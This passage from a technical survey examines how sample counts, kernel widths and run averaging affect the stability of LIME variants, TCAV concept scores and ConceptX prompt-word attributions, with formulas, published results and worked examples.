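Extra samples would bring the scores closer to the values in the row for the chosen width, but would not change those values. At an unlimited width, for example, each wheel's score has a standard deviation of about 0.05 with 100 samples and 0.016 with 1,000.

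### How many samples are enough

Early studies of LIME's instability often used tabular data. For such data, LIME usually generates random records instead of hiding segments, and gives more weight to records near the one being explained. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, explained one prediction by a breast-cancer classifier 100 times, using 1,000 new records each time and keeping the top five of 30 features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

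Their version of LIME chose features with LASSO, a regression method that can add features one at a time. At each step, it picks the feature with the strongest correlation with the error that remains. S-LIME adds a statistical test of whether the leading feature would still beat the runner-up in a repeat with fresh samples. The gap between their correlations must satisfy:

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

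The correlations are ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, σ̂² is the estimated variance of the difference for a single sample, and Z_α sets the confidence level. The 2 is there because both the current run and the repeat contain noise. If the gap is too small, S-LIME estimates the number of samples it needs and starts again:

$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

Z_p is the gap divided by the square root in the first formula. At 95% confidence, Z_α is 1.645. If 1,000 samples give a Z_p of 0.8, the method requires about 4,200.

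Zhou and colleagues compared 20 runs of each method on the cancer classifier and on a neural network that predicted sepsis from hospital records. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between runs. The sepsis results are for one of the two patients they tested.

| Features compared | Cancer, LIME | Cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
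| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

LIME used 1,000 samples throughout. S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the cancer model and 100,000 for the sepsis model, which had 600 features (25 measurements at 24 points in time). The improvement therefore came from more computation, which S-LIME used where the test showed that more samples were needed.

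The test cannot separate two features with equal effects, however many samples are drawn, so S-LIME needs an upper limit on the sample count. In the cancer example, two features had such similar effects that either could rank fifth. S-LIME also uses a preset kernel width, so it can make the order repeatable without showing whether another width would reverse it.

Using many samples may take too long for some purposes. In *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020), explaining an image classifier's output took about 20 seconds with 100 samples, and three repeats gave noticeably different results. The time grew in proportion to the number of samples, so 10,000 would have taken more than half an hour. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) adds that each query to a commercial model can cost money. The paper calls the number of samples the "neighbourhood size",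 a term that is easy to confuse with the kernel width.

### Stability and local accuracy

A wider kernel usually makes the fit more stable because it gives useful weight to more samples, spread over a larger region. Widely spaced points determine the slope of a line more precisely than points close together. But a straight line may describe a curved function poorly over a wide region.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (*OptiLIME*, 2020) measured this trade-off on a curve with one input. They ran LIME at many kernel widths and recorded R², which measures how well the line fitted the model's outputs, and an index of how consistent the coefficients were between runs. As the width increased, R² tended to fall and consistency to rise.

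The analyst sets a minimum R², and OptiLIME searches for the largest kernel width that reaches it. In the curve example, the search tried 20 random widths, then 40 chosen using the earlier results. Each trial required new LIME runs, so finding a good width can take far more computation than producing the final explanation.

The researchers also applied OptiLIME to a model of death risk that used 79 features from 14,407 people. With a target R² of 0.9, one more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 points to that of a 49-year-old. The method chose a slightly larger kernel width for the older person, so the two scores describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, which may account for some of the difference.

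A high R² shows that a linear function fits the model well within the chosen neighbourhood, but not that the kernel width is right. The analyst still has to decide whether the question concerns small changes or large ones. In the three-segment example, a linear fit with a width of 0.1 matches the model's output almost perfectly on the images with one hidden segment and gives both wheels a score of 0. Those scores would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the model needs wheels at all.

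Visani and colleagues also argue against the ridge penalty. Ridge regression helps when data are noisy, but LIME's data come directly from the model and contain no measurement error. In their example, the default penalty flattened the fitted line at narrow widths and lowered R². Narrowing the kernel can therefore make the fit less stable and less accurate if the penalty is kept.

### When the weights are almost zero

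*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) reports an extreme case of this problem in images. The study explained one image from each of 100 ImageNet classes with ten random seeds and compared the top 20 segments across seeds. At a kernel width of 0.25, LIME's average Jaccard overlap was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples.

An overlap of 0.4 means that two lists of 20 share about 11 segments, which may be little better than chance. If an image had 40 segments, as in one of the paper's calculations, two random lists of 20 would share 10 on average.

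The researchers measured distance differently from the cosine default. Their weight depends on the number of hidden segments, s, whatever the total:

$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{s}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

They write the width as σ. The same value of 0.25 gives very different weights in the two formulas, as a 20-segment image shows:

| Hidden segments | Cosine formula, width 0.25 | GLIME paper's formula, width 0.25 | GLIME paper's formula, width 5 |
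|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.0000001 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ | 0.55 |

The overlap of 0.4 therefore does not show how stable LIME is with its default cosine distance. An analyst who reports a kernel width also needs to report the distance and the kernel formula, since the width alone does not identify the neighbourhood.

Tiny weights allow the penalty to dominate the fit. The effect is easiest to see with a single segment that is visible in half of n samples, all with the same weight w. If the model has no intercept, ridge regression multiplies the segment's unpenalised score by:

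$$\frac{nw/2}{\lambda+nw/2}$$

With 1,000 samples, λ = 1 and a weight of 0.5, the score keeps 99.6% of its size. If the weight is 0.0000001, which the GLIME paper's formula gives an image with one hidden segment, the score keeps about 0.006%. It would take about 18 million such samples for the score to keep half its size. Most samples have far smaller weights because they hide many segments. With 20 segments, only about one random image in 50,000 hides at most one segment.

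Shrinking every score by the same factor would not change their order, but the weights are also extremely uneven. At this width, hiding one fewer segment multiplies an image's weight by about 9 million, so the fit depends on the few images closest to the original, and these change with the seed.

At narrow kernel widths, LIME's instability seems to come more from the uneven sample weights than from the regression's penalty. Tan and colleagues found that giving all samples equal weight made LIME more stable, while removing the penalty helped only a little. When most samples have almost no weight, the regression has too little information to separate the segments' effects, even without a penalty.

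### Sampling closer to the original

GLIME avoids the tiny weights by drawing most of its samples near the original and weighting them equally. GLIME-Binomial still hides segments, but keeps each one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). It approaches the same limit as LIME at the same width. GLIME-Gauss adds random noise to the input instead of hiding segments, so it estimates a different quantity.

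The paper reports that both versions were stable with 200 to 400 samples at a width of 0.25. A second set of results gives these overlaps for the top 20 segments:

| Width | Binomial, 128 samples | Binomial, 1,024 samples | Gauss, 128 samples | Gauss, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.872 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.875 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.883 | 0.915 |
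| 5 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.865 | 0.910 |

The Binomial result at 0.25 may not be as good as it looks. The published formula keeps each segment visible with probability 0.9999999. For an image with 40 segments, 1,000 samples would have less than a 1% chance of including even one hidden segment. With no hidden segments, the regression would have nothing to compare, every segment would tie, and the software could return the same arbitrary list in every run.

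Such ties would produce an overlap higher than 0.952, so the experiments may have used a different scale from the formula. Even so, the sharp fall at a width of 0.5 is a reason for caution. GLIME-Gauss's overlap of about 0.9 at every width is better evidence of stability, though not for the effect of hiding segments.

At a width of 5, GLIME-Binomial keeps each segment with probability 0.51, so its samples are almost the same as LIME's. With 1,024 samples, its overlap was 0.661, which means that two lists of 20 segments shared about 16. Sampling noise can therefore change the list even when the weights are not tiny.

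Tan and colleagues also tested LIME with six fillers, five of them plain colours and the sixth each segment's average colour. The overlap for the top-ranked segment stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples. Some of this disagreement could be noise between runs, but changing the filler also changes the scores that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows.

### Adding prior knowledge

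BayLIME reduces the noise by combining the sampled data with a prior estimate of each score. The prior can come from explanations of similar inputs, another explanation method or a tool that checks the model for faults. In a simplified case with one feature and equal sample weights w, the prior's share of the final score is:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha wn}$$

Here λ is the strength of the prior and α is the precision of the new data. If λ/α is 20 and each sample has a weight of 0.5, the prior supplies 29% of the score with 100 samples and 4% with 1,000. If λ/α is 200, the shares are 80% and 29%. The prior's share falls towards zero as n grows, so it does not change the limit, but it can strongly affect the scores at any practical sample size. LIME's ordinary ridge penalty works the same way, with a prior estimate of zero for every score.

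Zhao and colleagues repeated explanations of house-price predictions 200 times. With fewer than about 200 samples, LIME's rankings agreed poorly between runs, and an informative prior improved the agreement. BayLIME without prior information was no more consistent than LIME. With some priors, agreement first fell as the number of samples increased, because noisy new data began to outweigh a prior that was the same in every run.

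They then drew 5,000 random pairs of kernel widths and measured how much the scores changed relative to the change in width. Informative priors made the scores less sensitive to the width. This follows from the method because the prior does not depend on the width. Lower sensitivity does not show that the scores are more accurate, and the researchers acknowledge that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad".

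In a separate test, the researchers used image classifiers with a backdoor, a small pattern that causes a deliberate mistake, and compared the area each explanation highlighted with the pattern's known location. The priors improved accuracy slightly for two types of backdoor. For one, the overlap was 0.385 with LIME and 0.406 with BayLIME, even though the prior had missed the pattern completely. For the other, it rose from 0.599 to 0.637.

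### Choosing samples by experimental design

*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) reduces the number of model evaluations by choosing the samples instead of drawing them at random. It uses D-optimal design, which selects the points that minimise the joint uncertainty of the coefficients. With one feature, the best design has two points at equal distances on either side of the input. The method gets more samples by randomly shifting these points slightly, and it also includes the original input.

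The researchers tested it on the curve from the OptiLIME paper. They explained 11 inputs 100 times each, using only ten samples per explanation. The average error within the neighbourhood was lower than LIME's for all but one of the inputs, which was at the edge of the data.

At one input, with a kernel width of 0.01, the correlation between the fitted line and the model averaged 0.39 for LIME and 0.96 for Green LIME. Changing a line's slope can change only the sign of its correlation with a given curve, so LIME's average implies that its fitted slope had the wrong sign in about 30% of runs. At that width, almost no random samples were close enough to the input to be useful.

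Green LIME still requires a choice of kernel width. Stadler and colleagues set the widths with OptiLIME's procedure, whose repeated runs could require as many evaluations as Green LIME saves. For some inputs, a larger sample increased the error, which they attribute to a poor choice of neighbourhood. They suggest extending the method to image segments, but their experiment covers only one numerical feature.

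### From segments to concepts

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) adapted LIME's approach to check concept explanations of retinal photographs. It measures how image segments affect a model's response to each of three concepts, whereas LIME measures their effect on a model's prediction. The concepts are lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The responses came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images.

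ConceptSMILE divides each photograph into about seven segments and turns random sets of them black. It then records the change in each concept's response. To weight an altered photograph, it uses another neural network to represent the original and altered versions as lists of numbers, and measures the distance between them:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\text{distance}^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This differs from counting hidden segments, because blacking out one segment may change the representation more than blacking out another. Finally, the method fits XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the change in response from which segments are hidden. Unlike LIME's linear model, XGBoost can represent interactions between segments.

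The experiments used 40 photographs, with 50 perturbed samples of each. The researchers compared two distance measures and several types of fitted model, but did not vary the number of samples or the kernel width in that comparison. Their list of settings does not give the kernel width.

| Fitted model and distance | R², MedSAM | R², vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, cosine | 0.53 | 0.33 |
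| Linear, Wasserstein | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| XGBoost, cosine | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| XGBoost, Wasserstein | 0.85 | 0.51 |

Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution must shift to match another. The higher R² values for XGBoost may partly reflect overfitting, because the paper's formulas measure the fit on the same altered photographs used to train the model. A flexible model can fit 50 examples closely without predicting new ones well.

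The choice of distance sometimes had a large effect on the explanation. Attribution accuracy measures whether the highlighted segments contain the right structure. For the vision-language model's blood-vessel concept in one dataset, it fell from 0.55 with cosine distance to 0.05 with Wasserstein distance. For MedSAM's blood-vessel concept in another dataset, it rose from 0.78 to 0.92. Without results for other sample sizes and kernel widths, it is hard to tell how much of each change came from the distance and how much from noise.

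The noise would be easy to remove by evaluating every on-off pattern of the seven segments. There are 128 patterns, or 127 without the fully black image that the experiments excluded, which is about two and a half times the 50 runs that Mollapour and colleagues used.

Similarly, if an analyst using ordinary LIME hides whole concepts and there are only about ten of them, the analyst could evaluate every combination of hidden concepts once and then refit the linear model at several kernel widths without rerunning the image model. Any change in the concepts' ranking would then come from the width.

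## TCAV, the number of random examples and the number of runs

TCAV scores a concept for a whole class without hiding any part of the input. Its samples are random reference pictures rather than coalitions, and it contrasts them with pictures of the concept. The analyst chooses how many random pictures to use in each run and how many runs to average. Using more pictures per run stabilises the concept's direction inside the model, but the score can stay almost as noisy as before. Averaging more runs steadies the score, but if the runs divide a fixed supply of pictures, each run gets fewer, which can pull the average towards a neutral 0.5.

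### How TCAV scores a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter when a model recognises zebras, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and N random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the model up to a chosen layer and record the activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept direction.
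4. For each zebra photograph, measure how fast the zebra logit rises as the activations move along that direction. This rate is the photograph's sensitivity.
5. Calculate the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. This is the TCAV score.

In symbols, the sensitivity of input x and the score for a set X of class inputs are:

$$S(x)=\nabla h(a(x))\cdot v,\qquad \text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X:S(x)>0\}|}{|X|}$$

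Here a(x) is the layer's activations, h is the class logit as a function of those activations, and v is the concept direction. A score near 1 means the concept raises the class logit for most of the class's inputs, and a score near 0 means it rarely does. A score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the classifier many times, typically 500, and tested whether the average score differed from 0.5. A significant difference is evidence that the concept has some effect, but two analysts using different random pictures could still get quite different scores from a single run.

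### The direction and the 1/N rule

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how the direction varies with N. Their main theorem covers logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It keeps the concept examples fixed and lets N grow, because labelled concept examples are scarce and random ones are plentiful. If β_N is the direction fitted with N random examples, then for large N:

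$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N-\beta_\infty)\;\to\;\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$$

The direction's errors around its limit β_∞ approach a normal distribution, and their standard deviation shrinks as 1/√N. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The random examples surround the average concept example, so that some of them lie well beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's intercept, α_N, falls at a rate that makes N·exp(α_N) settle at a constant.
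- The fitted direction converges to a fixed limit.
- Extreme activations are rare enough for certain exponential averages to be finite.

The third assumption is that the direction converges, and the theorem adds the rate. With one further technical condition, the direction's variance (the sum of its components' variances) falls as 1/N.

The rule is easiest to see in a simpler method, "difference of means", which subtracts the average activations of the random examples from those of the concept examples. The average of N independent examples has a variance proportional to 1/N, so the rule is exact for this method at every N.

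Wenkmann and Garreau tested values of N from 10 to 300. At each value they computed 50 directions from fresh random examples and measured their variance, then repeated the whole procedure ten times. The tests covered four types of data:

| Data | Models | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ResNet-50 and other image classifiers | Striped, zigzagged, dotted |
| Tables | A small income classifier | Male, female |
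| Text | BERT and SmolLM2, two language models | Positive, negative and neutral adjectives |
| Images with text | CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 | Striped, zigzagged, dotted |

They conclude that the variance fell approximately as 1/N throughout. The curves they fitted to the results, of the form a/N + b, show that this was much closer to the truth for some classifiers than for others. An exact 1/N rule would divide the variance by 30 between N = 10 and N = 300. For one layer of ResNet-50, the curves give:

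| Method for finding the direction | Fitted variance | N = 10 | N = 300 | Variance divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 6.9 |
| Linear SVM | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6 |

The linear SVM, the default in the original TCAV software, barely improved. This may be because its training procedure takes random steps and can stop short of the best solution. More random examples would not necessarily remove this noise.

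Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, also attribute much of the variation in TCAV scores to the classifier. They replaced the SVM with a formula that, for two groups, gives the same direction as the difference of means. The scores then varied less in tests on five datasets and four model architectures.

### Why the score can stay noisy

A more stable direction makes the sensitivities more stable, and their variance also falls as 1/N. However, the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so a tiny change in one near zero can change whether that input is counted. Wenkmann and Garreau call inputs with such sensitivities "borderline points".

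Ten invented zebra photographs show the effect. Two runs use different random pictures:

| Photographs | Sensitivity, run A | Sensitivity, run B | Positive in A | Positive in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.41 to 0.89 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 and 10 | −0.30, −0.50 | −0.31, −0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| TCAV score | | | 0.8 | 0.6 |

No sensitivity changed by more than 0.03, but the score fell by a quarter.

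Suppose photograph 7 has an average sensitivity of 0.002 and a standard deviation between runs of 0.02 at N = 100. If the noise is normally distributed, its sensitivity and its vote behave very differently as N grows:

| N | Variance of the sensitivity | Chance of a positive vote | Variance of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0040 | 51% | 0.250 |
| 300 | 0.00013 | 57% | 0.245 |
| 10,000 | 0.000004 | 84% | 0.133 |
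| 40,000 | 0.000001 | 98% | 0.022 |

As the number of examples rises from 10 to 300, the variance of the sensitivity falls by a factor of 30, while the variance of the vote falls by only 2%. The vote's variance would look constant over that range, although it would approach zero with enough examples. It would stay at 0.25 only if the average sensitivity were exactly zero.

Using more zebra photographs may not help either, because their sensitivities are all measured along the same direction and can change sign together. Aslam and colleagues prove an extreme case. If the model after the chosen layer is linear apart from a constant, as it often is after the final pooling layer of an image classifier, every input has the same sensitivity. The score is then always 0 or 1, and for a neutral concept it flips between them at random.

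Wenkmann and Garreau report that the score's variance stayed roughly constant in most settings, often after an initial fall. Their fitted curves are more mixed:

| Model and method | Score variance, N = 10 | Score variance, N = 300 | Variance divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, linear SVM | 0.0048 | 0.0031 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50, logistic regression | 0.0053 | 0.0015 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-50, difference of means | 0.0046 | 0.0005 | 9.8 |
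| BERT, difference of means | 0.045 | 0.0015 | 30 |

In the BERT example (one of two layers tested), the curve does not level off. This is plausible if few inputs have a sensitivity of exactly zero. When sensitivities are spread smoothly around zero, a less noisy direction leaves fewer of them close enough to zero to change sign, and the score's variance can also fall as 1/N. Part of the levelling-off on ResNet-50 therefore seems to come from the classifier, since the SVM's direction had hardly stabilised either.

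### Averaging runs and splitting a budget

If the runs are independent and each score has variance σ², the average of s scores has variance σ²/s. In the zebra example, suppose photographs 7 and 8 always change sign together and are equally likely to be positive or negative. The score is then 0.8 or 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 0.02, whatever the value of N.

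Extra runs need extra random examples, so Wenkmann and Garreau also tested the effect of adding runs while keeping the total number of examples fixed. They divided 2,000 random pictures equally among s runs, averaged the scores and repeated this ten times to measure the variance of the average. They then repeated the whole experiment ten times. The variance fell as the number of runs rose, even though each run used fewer pictures.

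Their fitted curves help explain when splitting works. If one run's score has variance a/N + b, and R examples are divided among s runs, the average has variance:

$$\frac1s\left(\frac{a}{R/s}+b\right)=\frac{a}{R}+\frac{b}{s}$$

Splitting reduces only the second term, the part of the variance that more examples per run would not remove. For logistic regression on ResNet-50, the curve implies a standard deviation of 0.012 with ten runs of 200 pictures and 0.007 with 50 runs of 40. For the BERT example where the curve does not level off, it implies about 0.015 either way, so the extra runs would not help.

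For a stable direction, such as one for removing a bias from a model or steering its behaviour, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as possible in one run. They cite a finding that the difference of means is about 46 times faster than logistic regression. For stable scores, such as those for ranking concepts, they recommend averaging several runs with a modest number of random examples in each.

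### Whether small runs shift the score

The experiment with 2,000 pictures measured the variance of the average score, but not whether smaller runs shift that average.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show that such a shift is likely. In their model, one input's sensitivity has mean μ and variance σ²/N, with normally distributed noise. Its chance of a positive vote, and so its average score over many runs, is:

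$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula contains N but not the number of runs. Reducing N moves the average towards 0.5 unless μ is zero, and averaging more runs of the same size does not move it back. N can therefore change the target quantity, as k can in CONE-SHAP, while the number of runs acts like M.

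For an input with μ/σ = 0.05, the noise-free vote is 1. Dividing 2,000 random examples in different ways gives:

| Runs | Examples per run | Mean score | Standard deviation of the average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

"Typical error" is the root-mean-square distance from 1. Two hundred small runs give the most repeatable score but also the least accurate. Splitting the examples into more runs does not always make the score more stable. Here, ten runs vary more than one because a single run of 2,000 is almost always positive, while runs of 200 often differ in sign.

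Shifts in opposite directions for different inputs can cancel in the class score. If half the inputs have a positive sensitivity and the other half an equally strong negative one, the class score stays at 0.5 for every N. Schnoor and colleagues therefore warn that their result for single inputs does not show how every class score behaves.

When the shifts do not cancel, they can change the order of concepts. Suppose stripes have a weak positive effect on nine of ten zebra photographs (μ/σ = 0.05) and an equally weak negative effect on the tenth, while grass has a strong positive effect on seven and a strong negative effect on three. With 2,000 examples per run, the average score is 0.89 for stripes and 0.70 for grass. With 40 per run, the average for stripes falls to 0.60 while grass stays at 0.70, so averaging thousands of these smaller runs would still put grass first.

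An analyst can check for this by comparing average scores at two values of N, with enough runs at each to make the noise small.

### Replacing votes with graded scores

Schnoor and colleagues recommend using the whole supply of examples to find one direction, then giving partial votes to inputs near zero. Their method, α-TCAV, divides each sensitivity by its estimated standard deviation between runs, τ, and averages the results over the m inputs in the class:

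$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

The setting κ controls how sharply the vote changes as the sensitivity crosses zero. A very large κ gives ordinary TCAV. At κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed noise and a flat prior.

If τ is 0.02 for all ten zebra photographs, photograph 7 gets a vote of 0.69 in run A and 0.31 in run B, where ordinary TCAV gives 1 and 0. The score falls from 0.75 to 0.66, less than half the change of 0.2 under ordinary TCAV.

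Setting κ to 1/√(s − 1) gives the same average score as splitting the examples among s runs, with no larger variance. For a neutral concept, the variance is about a third lower. This setting also keeps the shift towards 0.5. The guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the direction's true covariance, which in practice must be estimated.

The researchers tested these methods on photographs of birds, using ten attributes, ten species and three trained networks. They computed 250 sets of directions each with 40, 160 and 400 examples. The variance of the class score fell as the number of examples grew for every method, including ordinary TCAV, though generally more slowly than 1/N. Ordinary TCAV with a single direction varied most. The graded methods hardly changed the overall ranking of concepts. With κ = 1, the ranking closely matched that of ordinary TCAV, and with the other setting it closely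 matched that of the average of five runs.

### Variation that more random examples leave in place

Wenkmann and Garreau's 1/N result treats the concept examples as fixed, but another analyst might collect different pictures of stripes. For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the direction's covariance when both sets are random:

$$\frac{\Sigma_{\text{random}}}{N}+\frac{\Sigma_{\text{concept}}}{n}$$

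Here n is the number of concept examples. If concept examples and random examples vary equally, then with 50 concept examples and 300 random ones, the concept examples account for 86% of the total variance. Even an unlimited supply of random examples would remove only the other 14%. Repeated runs that reuse the same 50 concept examples would not reveal the variance those examples contribute.

In a supplementary experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau found that larger sets of concept examples generally made the direction more stable. They caution that a larger set can still represent the concept badly. They also say that their work does not establish which method is best for later tasks, and that suitable sample sizes need recalibrating for a new model, layer or version of TCAV.

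The source of the random examples matters too. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found in a skin-cancer classifier that the choice of comparison images can substantially change what a direction means. Drawing more images from the same source makes the direction more precise but doesn't correct its meaning. They recommend computing directions at several layers, because a concept's direction may affect the model differently from one layer to another. *ICON decomposition* (2026) adds that a concept's score can include the contribution of other concepts that tend to occur with it.

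The bird experiment shows that this kind of error can remain as the noise falls. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a direction based on all the photographs can partly reflect the species. Schnoor and colleagues therefore built a second reference direction by comparing birds with and without an attribute within each species, then averaging across species. The two references sometimes gave considerably different scores. As the number of examples grew, the scores from some graded methods varied less but moved slightly further from the species-balanced reference.

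## ConceptX and sampled coalitions in language-model prompts

ConceptX scores the content words of a prompt by how much each one moves a language model's response towards a target text. Its sampling ratio sets how many coalitions it evaluates. Like the number of random examples in TCAV, this ratio affects both the noise in the scores and the quantity they estimate. At low ratios, the words rank as they would if each were removed on its own. At a ratio of 1, they rank by a score close to the Banzhaf value, which can reverse the order. A language model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so scores can vary even when ConceptX evaluates every coalition.

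### From prompt to score

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady introduced ConceptX in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*. The method has four steps:

1. Extract the content words, such as nouns and verbs, and look them up in ConceptNet, a large database of links between everyday concepts. Words with many links become the concepts.
2. Choose coalitions of these concepts. For each coalition, remove or replace the other concepts and leave the rest of the prompt as it was.
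3. Generate a response to each altered prompt.
4. Convert the response and the target text into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measure the cosine similarity between them.

A concept's score is the average similarity to a target for the sampled coalitions that include the concept, minus the average for those that do not. The target can be the model's original response, a reference text or a word for some aspect of the response, such as "harmful".

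Removing words can leave an ungrammatical prompt, so ConceptX can replace them instead. In "Describe the ideal qualities of a leader in a team", GPT-4o mini might replace "team" with the more neutral "group". Another version uses antonyms from ConceptNet, or a random word if there is no antonym. Each choice gives a different value function, just as changing the filler colour does for images. If an analyst generates new replacements for each run, the value function can also change between runs.

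### Which coalitions ConceptX evaluates

For n concepts, the method always evaluates the n coalitions that omit exactly one concept. The sampling ratio r and a cap M then determine the total number of coalitions:

$$N=\min\big(M,\ \lfloor (2^n-1)\,r\rfloor\big)$$

The count 2ⁿ − 1 leaves out the empty coalition. If N is less than n, ConceptX uses only the n mandatory coalitions. Otherwise it adds N − n others at random.

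Short prompts need a surprisingly high ratio before any random coalitions appear:

| Concepts | Non-empty coalitions | Lowest ratio with a random coalition | Coalitions evaluated at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.57 | 3, all mandatory |
| 4 | 15 | 0.33 | 4, all mandatory |
| 6 | 63 | 0.11 | 6, all mandatory |
| 8 | 255 | 0.035 | 25, including 17 random |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.011 | 102, including 92 random |

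Many of the prompts in the ConceptX experiments were short. Ten film-review phrases that the paper lists as examples have one to five concepts each. At a ratio of 0.1, none of them would get a random coalition, while a prompt with ten concepts would get 92. Scores computed with the same ratio for prompts of different lengths may therefore measure different quantities.

### From leave-one-out to Banzhaf

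With only the mandatory coalitions, a concept's score depends on its leave-one-out score, which is the fall in similarity when that concept alone is missing. If ℓᵢ is the leave-one-out score of concept i and ℓ̄ is the average over all n concepts, then:

$$\phi_i=\frac{n}{n-1}\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$$

The scores rank the concepts in the same order as leave-one-out, and they add up to zero before ConceptX normalises them. A negative score means only that removing the concept matters less than average.

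With all 2ⁿ coalitions, the same subtraction gives the Banzhaf value, which weights every coalition equally. LIME's scores also approach this value as the kernel widens. ConceptX leaves out the empty coalition even at r = 1, which changes the scores but not their order.

Suppose the prompt is "Cheap budget holidays in Norway". "Cheap" (A) and "budget" (B) are redundant, so including either one or both adds 0.6 to the similarity. "Holidays" (C) and "Norway" (D) add 0.2 each. The full prompt has a similarity of 1.0 and the empty coalition has 0.

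Omitting A or B leaves the similarity at 1.0, and omitting C or D lowers it to 0.8. The three mandatory coalitions that include A have an average similarity of 0.87, and the one without it has a similarity of 1.0, so A scores −0.13. For C, the corresponding values are 0.93 and 0.80, so C scores 0.13.

The table gives the average scores over all possible random draws at each ratio:

| Ratio | Coalitions | Average score of A or B | Average score of C or D | Higher |
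|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 4 | −0.13 | 0.13 | C and D |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.16 | C and D |
| 0.6 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.15 | A and B |
| 0.8 | 12 | 0.21 | 0.14 | A and B |
| 1 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.12 | A and B |
| All, including the empty coalition | 16 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A and B |

Repeating the explanation thousands of times at r = 0.4 would still put C above A, just as extra draws in CONE-SHAP do not correct for a small k. Single runs at that ratio are also noisy. Of the 55 ways to choose the two random coalitions, C scores higher than A in 36, A scores higher in 17, and they tie in two. At ratios up to 0.3, the choice of coalitions is not random, so repeated runs would appear perfectly stable.

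The Banzhaf values here equal the Shapley values because the concepts interact only in pairs. The two can differ when three or more interact. If three words were interchangeable and worth 0.6 together, each would have a Shapley value of 0.20 but a Banzhaf value of 0.15. A fourth word that always added 0.18 would rank below them by Shapley value and above them by Banzhaf value.

With only four concepts, an analyst can avoid choosing a sampling ratio by generating all 16 responses and calculating exact Shapley values, as with full enumeration in KernelSHAP.

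### The ratio test in TokenSHAP

ConceptX takes its sampling scheme from TokenSHAP (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), which scores individual tokens or longer pieces of a prompt. Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested sampling ratios from 0 to 1, with and without the mandatory coalitions, and compared the resulting scores with "true" Shapley values using cosine similarity.

With the mandatory coalitions included, accuracy was fairly stable at ratios of 0 and 0.1, where there were few or no other coalitions. At 0.2, the extra coalitions improved accuracy little and may have added noise. At ratios of 0.4 and above, the scores were more accurate than at the low ratios. Horovicz and Goldshmidt concluded that the mandatory coalitions make the method more robust.

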